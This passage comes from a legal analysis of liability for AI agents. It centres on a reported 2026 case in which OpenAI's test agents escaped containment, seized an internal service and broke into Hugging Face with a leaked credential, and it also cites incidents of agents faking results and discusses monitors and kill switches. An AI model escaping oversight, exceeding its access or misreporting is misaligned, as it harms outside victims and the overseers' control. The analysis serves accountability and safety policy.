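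The harder problem for LASST is proving knowledge. A negligence claimant can rely on what OpenAI should have known, but the computer-crime statute covers only someone who acts knowingly, and OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but it does not settle whose knowledge counts.

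The relevant knowledge could be the agents' own. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". A court would have to decide whether an agent's written reasoning counts as the company's knowledge.

The other answer is wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied that term to someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI can argue that its staff investigated the alerts, while LASST can reply that the same staff restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

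LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair because others bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, so a court could apply something like Hand's formula to this claim.

The November plaintiffs would avoid questions about particular precautions because they object to whole activities, such as developing superintelligence. But they must persuade a judge that those activities are unlawful or a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public rights. In products liability cases, courts have been reluctant to condemn a whole category of product. The November suit rests on different law, but courts may be equally reluctant to condemn a whole category of research.

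### Whether the duty covers an internal test

If Hugging Face instead sued OpenAI for negligence, it would first have to establish that a duty of care applied to a model that OpenAI used only in-house. O'Keefe and colleagues' first sample duty applies to anyone who develops an agent, so it would cover the experimental model. Their duty on deployers probably would not cover it, because OpenAI had not made the model available to others.

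A law-following agent could have attacked a practice target with its owner's permission, which is lawful, and left Hugging Face alone. This answers one objection OpenAI might raise, that a security test requires an agent to behave like a hacker. OpenAI could better object that a developer cannot make an unfinished model reliable without first testing it. A court could meet this objection by accepting secure containment as reasonable care while a model is still unreliable. OpenAI's choice of safeguards would then be central to the case. The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off specific safeguards is a human decision.

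Without a statute, Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering purely financial losses, because negligence law usually doesn't compensate them. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income in negligence. Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its own servers and data, and that it was specifically targeted rather than being one of thousands of nearby businesses. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might have a separate claim under their contract.

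### What rivals did and which precautions were available

There is little public evidence of how other developers isolated similar tests in early July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents don't establish what containment was customary, but OpenAI could cite the total to show that careful firms have them too. Hugging Face could cite any that came to light before July to show that the danger was well known.

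OpenAI's own practice may be better evidence. The company already monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and offered customers an automatic reviewer of agents' riskier actions. It did not use that reviewer in these tests, and its monitoring had focused on coding rather than research. The equivalent in the tugboat case would be an owner putting working radios on some tugs but not on the ones that sailed into the storm.

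Hugging Face could propose several precautions.

| Precaution | Evidence that it might have helped | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the test on 27 June | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service the day before | The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| Keep the tests off after 5 July | Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart | Staff had repaired the flaw they found, and the agents used a different one |
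| Monitor the agents' reasoning | OpenAI says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | OpenAI expanded the system after studying the intrusion |
| Remove tasks that no model had ever solved | These were 198 of 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board | Unsolved tasks are the best way to detect a new ability |

Each precaution also raises a causation problem. An earlier alert would have prevented the intrusion only if someone had stopped the agents, and the on-call staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue. Hugging Face would therefore have to argue for both monitoring and a rule about when to stop the agents. Removing the unsolved tasks might only have reduced the risk, because some of the discussion concerned other tasks.

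OpenAI has since tested another precaution, the instructions and software it uses for its coding product. In preliminary experiments, it found that these could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. That finding would support an argument that a reasonable alternative design existed, especially if telling an agent to stay within bounds does not make it worse at attacking the practice target. OpenAI would answer that it runs such tests with few restrictions to learn the most a model can do.

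### Burden, probability and loss

Nobody has published figures for the burden of these precautions, the probability of an intrusion as it stood in early July, or Hugging Face's loss. Delangue asked for $100 million of computing power as a contribution to cyber defence, so a court could not treat that figure as a measure of damage.

Invented figures can show what the experts would argue about. Suppose an intrusion into another company's systems would cost $20 million on average, and keeping the tests paused for two more weeks would cost $1 million. The extra pause would have been worth its cost if it reduced the chance of an intrusion by more than five percentage points.

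Suppose too that both experts put the chance of another escape at 40 per cent, even after the repairs of 5 and 6 July, and agree that the pause would have removed three-quarters of that risk. If one escape in five would lead to a serious intrusion, the pause would have saved $1.2 million and OpenAI should have ordered it. If only one in 20 would, the pause would have saved $300,000 and OpenAI could reasonably restart. The case could depend on how likely an escaped agent was to harm outsiders, so it matters when OpenAI learned of the May activity on Hugging Face's site.

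The probability also changed over time, as the risk to the barges did when a storm approached. A precaution that looked excessive in April might have been a small burden compared with the risk by 7 July. The burden of a pause should include the delay to test results as well as idle staff, because the results help OpenAI choose safeguards before it releases a model. A short pause would only postpone those results, however.

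### The records that would matter

Hugging Face would most want the records of the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and of the decision to restart on 7 July. It would also want whatever the internal team wrote in late May and the names of those who received it. The outside investigation is of limited use here because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which came after most of the warnings.

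The agents' written reasoning from training would matter too. OpenAI reviewed it after the intrusion and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them as the main model's training went on. This is good evidence of what an earlier review could have found, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had seen the trend by July. OpenAI also used improved methods in the later review and knew what to look for.

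OpenAI might claim privilege over part of its investigation because its outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help them. As in *Capital One*, a court would ask whether OpenAI would have commissioned the same work anyway.

### The best case for each side

Hugging Face would base its case mainly on OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, traced an alert to agents misusing an internal service, and found an administrator-level compromise of that service. The company then resumed tests that rewarded agents for breaking into systems, with some safeguards off and tasks that no model had solved. It could have waited until someone had considered the warnings together. OpenAI also failed to notice the intrusion for more than a week, although its agents were leaving each other thousands of messages on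 the company's own systems.

OpenAI would ask the jury to consider what each employee could see at the time. Its staff investigated the alerts, shut down the compromised service, withdrew the credentials and repaired the flaw they had found. The agents then escaped through weaknesses nobody knew about. According to the company, no developer had faced a coordinated attack by its own agents before, and hindsight bias could make the warnings look clearer than they were. The tests also served a safety purpose, and a rule that punished every failed test might lead developers to test less.

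### What OpenAI's later measures can prove

OpenAI has changed its practices considerably since July. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

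Rule 407 and its California equivalent would bar Hugging Face from offering these measures as proof of negligence. But if OpenAI claimed that it could not have suspended its tests for two weeks in July, Hugging Face could cite the pauses in August and September. OpenAI could reply that a pause is easier to justify after a serious intrusion than before one. The rule does not exclude the repairs of 5 and 6 July, because they came before the harm.

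The other two measures would prove less than they seem to. OpenAI already meant to keep the July tests off the internet, so a policy of no live access would not have helped unless the company also enforced it better. A system that stops an agent within 35 seconds is useful only once someone gives the order, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until after the alert on 19 July, six days after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

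In LASST's suit, OpenAI could bring up the measures itself to argue that a court order is unnecessary because it has already dealt with the danger. LASST could answer that another model reached the internet in September, after OpenAI announced its August repairs. OpenAI could not have learned from that incident in July, but the incident is relevant to whether the company's agents might break out again.

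## Writing the standard into a statute

When OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, no American statute specified how much care the tests required. Legislators had already tried to write such a rule. Some bills included a duty of reasonable care but left most of the detail to the courts. The laws that have taken effect require less, mainly obliging developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

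### An open duty with a list of factors

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to the first of O'Keefe and colleagues' sample duties. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care not to produce one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Choi welcomed this wording as a step towards judging the people who build AI.

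The bill told courts to consider four things, none of them conclusive:

1. the quality of the developer's written safety protocol
2. how faithfully the developer followed it
3. whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk

Comparing protocols allows evidence of custom without making it decisive, as Hand did with the tugs. The list does not mention cost, so a court would have had to weigh the burden of a precaution under the word "reasonable". A drafter who wants juries to use Hand's formula should put it in the statute, because the mock jurors in Jaeger's first experiments paid much more attention to what other firms did than to cost.

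Only the attorney general could have enforced the duty, and it would have added little to a victim's own negligence claim. The bill's specific rules could have added more, because negligence per se requires the violation of a definite rule. One rule, for example, required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and a developer that trained a model without that ability would have violated it.

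Newsom objected that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training instead of by how people use them. This is a strong objection for a law-following duty. The office agent can break into a supplier's server because it can read old emails and log in to outside systems, and a model that cost less to train could do the same with that access.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, also relies on a list, but uses it to decide whether a model is defective. One factor is whether humans can control the model. According to a summary by the institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, the bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its business customers. The office agent's maker therefore couldn't pass its share of a judgment to the business by contract.

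### A presumption of care and a defence for testing

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. If the attorney general sued, a developer that had complied with the act's more specific duties, such as giving deployers documentation and reporting known discrimination, would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

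The duty never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law drops both the general duty of care and the presumption, and relies mainly on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions.

Colorado's presumption of reasonable care may have protected defendants less than it seems to. Anyone who sues over a lack of reasonable care normally has to prove it anyway. In many American courts, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence, which the attorney general would already have needed to prove carelessness. A presumption of care matters if the statute makes it hard to rebut, but Colorado's statute did not.

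A breach of the specific duties would not have proved negligence either. The developer would have lost the presumption, but a missing document does not show that the system was badly made. The supplier could not have used the act at all, because a law against discrimination is not meant to prevent computer intrusions.

Texas rewards testing more directly. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a defendant is not liable for a violation it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. It is also not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the NIST framework's profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

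This gives firms a reason to look for faults, but the defence depends on how the firm found the violation and does not itself require a repair. A separate provision gives a firm 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. If the office agent's maker could use the same defence in a negligence suit, it could rely on a test with 20 failures in 100 to defeat the claims that the test ought to help prove. The defence would be safer if it applied only to a developer that repaired the fault or restricted the agent within a reasonable time.

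The Texas defence covers few accidents. Most of the act's prohibitions apply to AI that someone develops or deploys with a forbidden aim, such as encouraging people to commit crimes. That aim is worse than negligence, and these prohibitions don't cover a developer that was merely careless.

### Duties to publish, report and undergo audits

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains no general duty of reasonable care. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but requires reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version New York's legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical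 harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for a state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to the idea of law-following. It includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The office agent would have to commit more than 25,000 intrusions, at $40,000 of damage each, in one incident to exceed the dollar threshold.

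The supplier could not therefore rely on negligence per se, because these laws aim to prevent catastrophes. A victim of a catastrophe might be able to, but would still have to prove causation, and that depends on which duty the developer broke:

- Failing to publish a framework rarely hurts anyone by itself.
- Failing to follow one is much better evidence, especially if the framework promised the precaution that would have prevented the harm.
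- A late report cannot have caused the incident it describes, although it may have left other people exposed to the next one.
- If the developer skipped an audit, the victim would have to show that an auditor would have found the fault and that the developer would then have repaired it.

Even without negligence per se, a jury could treat a broken promise in a framework as evidence of carelessness, as in the case of the truck without a reversing alarm. That gives developers a reason to promise little. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. An auditor who can only compare a developer's conduct with its own vague framework will find few violations.

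The Great American AI Act, a draft before Congress, is similar to the state laws. It would require large developers nationwide to publish and follow plans, report incidents and submit to audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Courts could impose civil penalties and order a developer to comply.

### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

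The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Members of Congress proposed several versions of such liability in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion became public.

| Proposal | Reported standard or aim | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and show reasonable precautions | Under negotiation in September |
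| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties against developers | Discussion draft of 7 October |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks on the first proposal. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable steps.

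A developer can sincerely aim to prevent a catastrophe and still take poor precautions. Requiring it to prove that its precautions were reasonable is therefore more demanding than requiring it to have that goal. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a court challenge, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by 14 September. If the override extended to ordinary negligence law, and only the government could enforce the new duty, the supplier would be worse off than today.

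The Hawley–Murphy bill is closer to the office agent's case. Before introducing it, Senator Josh Hawley spoke of making AI firms liable for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a lower bar for developers, who would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

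The condition about capability would protect very few developers, since almost any office agent can try a password it finds. The outcome would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard, so the court would again have to consider the permission check and its cost.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law lets some victims sue, but not for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Making developers civilly liable for missing safeguards would conflict with that exclusion unless Congress also changed it.

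Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill also carries criminal penalties. Prison is an unusual punishment for failing to know something one should have known. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. Roll Call reports that he pointed to state tort law as one existing remedy and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

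The third proposal's full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents. That aim does not settle the standard of care. Congress could help the supplier simply by allowing negligence claims for purely financial loss, in which case the supplier would still have to prove carelessness, or it could go as far as strict liability.

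Small differences in wording matter in the older drafts too. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the act also provides for liability where a reasonable alternative design was available. A discussion draft from March 2026 would instead impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Read literally, that duty comes close to strict liability, because the office agent's maker can foresee about 20 intrusions a year even with the permission check.

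Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act sets a standard of care that protects the agent's user rather than third parties. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent acting for a user must show the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" and must not cause the user foreseeable harm. An agent could satisfy both duties while breaking into a stranger's server on the user's behalf. The agent must also keep records for the user, but the user may have told it to delete them, so the supplier could find that the log had been lawfully deleted.

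By November, none of the three autumn proposals had become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and plan to pursue independent testing and clearer liability from January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The article relays a Reuters report that identified no specific bill. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires, so Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would have to reintroduce theirs.

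### Borrowing from corporate compliance

Companies have long had a duty to make others obey the law, because they act through employees they cannot fully control. In the United States, a company can be criminally liable for a crime an employee commits on the job, even if it tried to prevent it. Its efforts count mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge it and when a judge sets the fine.

The US Sentencing Guidelines reduce the fine for a company with an "effective compliance and ethics program". The company must use due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and promote a culture of obeying the law. It must assess its risks periodically and, at a minimum, have:

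1. written standards and procedures
2. oversight by the board and senior managers, with someone in daily charge who has enough resources and access to the board
3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority
4. training
5. monitoring, audits and a safe way to report suspicions
6. incentives for compliance and discipline for violations
7. a reasonable response to any offence, including changes to prevent another

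The guidelines also state that failing to prevent one offence does not necessarily mean the programme is ineffective. A law-following duty needs the same principle, because even a careful developer's agent will commit some intrusions.

The reduction can be large. A judge multiplies a base fine by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. At the starting score of 5, the range is 1.0–2.0. An effective programme subtracts three points, which lowers the range to 0.4–0.8. With a base fine of $4 million, the possible fine falls from $4–8 million to $1.6–3.2 million.

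In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the US Sentencing Commission reported that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. The figure understates how often good programmes help, since prosecutors may decide not to charge a company that has one. But it suggests that a promise of leniency does not by itself lead companies to build effective programmes.

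British law gives compliance a more central role. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. A similar offence of failing to prevent fraud has applied to large organisations since September 2025. An organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

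A jury considered the bribery defence in *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018). A small refurbishment company had paid bribes to win contracts. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped another one and reported the company to the police. The company argued that a firm of about 30 people did not need elaborate procedures, and pointed to its general policies on honesty and its controls on payments. The jury convicted the company. Reporting the bribery did not prove that it had tried properly to prevent it. Similarly, if the office agent's maker carried out an excellent investigation in July, that would not prove that the maker had been careful in March.

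Much of a compliance programme has an equivalent for agents.

| Measure for employees | Equivalent for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Keep people with a history of misconduct out of authority | Restrict logins by a version that has misused passwords |
| Train staff in the rules | Train the agent, then test it on situations it has not practised |
| Monitor and audit | Check logins against the accounts that the business may use |
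| Let staff report suspicions safely | Let engineers, customers and outsiders report intrusions |
| Respond to an offence | Find the cause and test the repair before the next release |

The most useful requirement to copy may be access to the board. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff did.

Discipline carries over less well to AI agents. An employee may obey a rule for fear of losing a job or going to prison, but a developer cannot assume that a threat will have the same effect on an agent, so the developer has to rely more on technical limits. However, a developer can put the same version of an agent through 3,000 doubtful logins and count what happens, which no employer can do with a clerk. A court can therefore reasonably expect better evidence from an AI developer than from an employer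 that its programme works.

A legislature could not apply the British offences to agents unchanged, because they require a person to commit the underlying crime and because the office agent works for the developer's customers rather than for the developer. It would have to write a new trigger, such as conduct that would be an offence if a human did it. It could still copy the British rule that the defendant must prove its procedures were good enough, without making carelessness a crime.

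### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer more than a presumption does, because a developer that meets its conditions escapes liability even if a jury might have found it careless. Ohio created one by statute in 2018 for data breaches. A company has a defence to certain tort claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

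The main attraction of a statutory safe harbour is certainty. A developer that knows which tests will protect it can budget for them, and an insurer can check whether the developer ran them. The developer also has less reason to fear that a jury will find every precaution it rejected obvious in hindsight. If the safe harbour covers only developers that test their agents and act on the results, it can encourage testing that developers would otherwise avoid for fear of having to disclose the results in litigation.

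Pearson (2026) argues instead for a negligence shield to protect end users, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. For the office agent, such a shield might protect the business that bought it. That makes sense if the business had no way to know about the risk, but not if it ignored a clear warning.

A safe harbour drafted so badly that it protects careful and careless developers alike helps the careless ones most. Suppose courts wrongly hold the office agent's maker liable for a quarter of the intrusions that reasonable care would not have prevented, and correctly hold it liable for half of those that the permission check would have stopped. With the check, the firm pays for five intrusions a year, or $200,000. Without it, the firm pays for 45, or $1.8 million. A harbour that protected the firm in both cases would save it nine times as much if it skipped the check.

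The conditions therefore have to exclude the careless firm, which a checklist may fail to do. If the list required a written policy and an annual red-team exercise but no permission check, the firm could comply and still allow 80 avoidable intrusions a year. Lists also go out of date, because an agent may change every few weeks while an official standard can take years to revise. Ohio's one-year rule helps only after somebody has revised the framework.

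Texas products liability law offers a compromise. A manufacturer that complied with a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question is presumed not liable. The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information while the government was setting the standard. The office agent's supplier could use a similar rule to argue that the standard did not cover stray passwords.

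A legislature could also list what developers must not do. Choi notes that organisations such as the Federal Trade Commission have begun to compile lists of the worst cybersecurity practices, and he calls for similar lists for AI. Experts who disagree about the best way to train an agent might easily agree that nobody should release one with access to every mailbox and no record of its logins. Breaking such a rule could support a finding of negligence per se, but complying with the list would not excuse a developer that was careless in some other way.

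### When "reasonable" is too vague

Open wording can fail in court, as it did in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a document with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do. If the FTC later accused the company of disobeying, each side would call an expert to testify on whether a missing measure was part of a reasonable programme. The judge would have to settle the dispute, in effect writing the programme one measure at a time, and it would be unfair to punish the company for breaking requirements that had not been decided before then.

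The decision still allows a statute to require reasonable care. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness could be unlawful but objected to the order. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel company over poor data security even though no rule listed the measures it needed. Negligence law has long made people pay damages for breaching an open standard.

The remedy therefore affects how precise the wording must be. If the supplier sues for $40,000, a jury can decide afterwards whether the firm should have installed the permission check. A regulator's order to change the firm's agent should name the check or set a measurable result. Criminal penalties need clear wording too, because people must be able to tell in advance what is a crime. The Hawley–Murphy bill's "reasonable safeguards" would be easier to defend as a rule for damages than as a basis for prison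 sentences.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is invented and does not come from any bill. It is meant for lawsuits over damages.

> **Illustrative clause: duty of care for AI agents**
>
> (1) When a developer trains, tests, runs, releases or updates an AI agent, it must take reasonable care to prevent the agent from doing anything that would be a listed offence if a person with the same information did it deliberately. The developer is liable for any loss its breach causes, including purely financial loss.
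>
> (2) Reasonable care requires every available precaution whose additional burden is less than the additional harm it can be expected to prevent. Gains from a listed offence do not count towards that burden.
>
> (3) The court must consider test results, red-team findings and incident counts, how the developer obtained them and what it did about them. It must also consider whether the developer omitted a test that a reasonable developer would have run.
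>
> (4) If the developer followed a safety standard approved under this Act within the past two years, and did not withhold or misstate an important result, the claimant must prove a lack of reasonable care. Otherwise the developer must prove that it took reasonable care.
>
> (5) The court must judge each precaution by what the developer knew, or could have learned through reasonable testing and monitoring, at its last reasonable opportunity to take that precaution before the harm.

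The phrase "a listed offence" lets the legislature start with crimes that are fairly easy to recognise, such as computer intrusion, fraud and forgery. Many violations of constitutional rights are not crimes, so government agents that commit them would need a separate provision. The words "if a person with the same information did it deliberately" avoid the question of whether an agent can have a guilty mind. They also protect an agent that uses an expired password after the supplier has told it the password is still valid. The words "trains, tests, runs" extend the duty to a model that never leaves the developer's own computers, as in the Hugging Face case.

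**The measure of care.** Subsection (2) is the marginal version of Hand's formula. It requires the permission check but not human review of every login. The word "available" excludes methods that nobody has invented but includes a simple limit on the agent's access. The sentence about gains bars the developer from counting a customer's profits from a stolen price list as part of the check's burden. That burden does include lawful tasks that the check blocks, and a fuller statute would state this.

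**The evidence that counts.** Subsection (3) requires the court to consider how the developer obtained a score, so a developer cannot use 3,000 tasks without an intrusion to prove that intrusions are rarer than one in 213,000. The words "what it did about them" protect a developer that found a fault and repaired it. The subsection's last sentence covers developers that avoid bad results by never testing.

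Whether a developer followed an approved standard determines only who has to prove the case. If the office agent's maker followed one, the supplier could still win by showing that the check was available and worth its cost. If the maker followed none and never tested its agent, it would have to prove, without figures of its own, that leaving out the check was reasonable. Approval lapses after two years so that an old standard does not protect developers indefinitely. The rule would be unfair until an authority had approved at least one standard that small developers could afford to follow, so subsection (4) should not take effect before then.

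**The date at which knowledge is judged.** Suppose the firm released its agent in March, a rival showed in April that a permission check worked, and the agent entered the supplier's server at the end of June. A court that considered only the knowledge available in March might excuse the firm. Under subsection (5), the firm must explain why it had not added the check by late June, but information it could have learned only in July does not count against it. If the check took four months to build, the firm would instead have to explain why it had not switched off some of the logins in the meantime.
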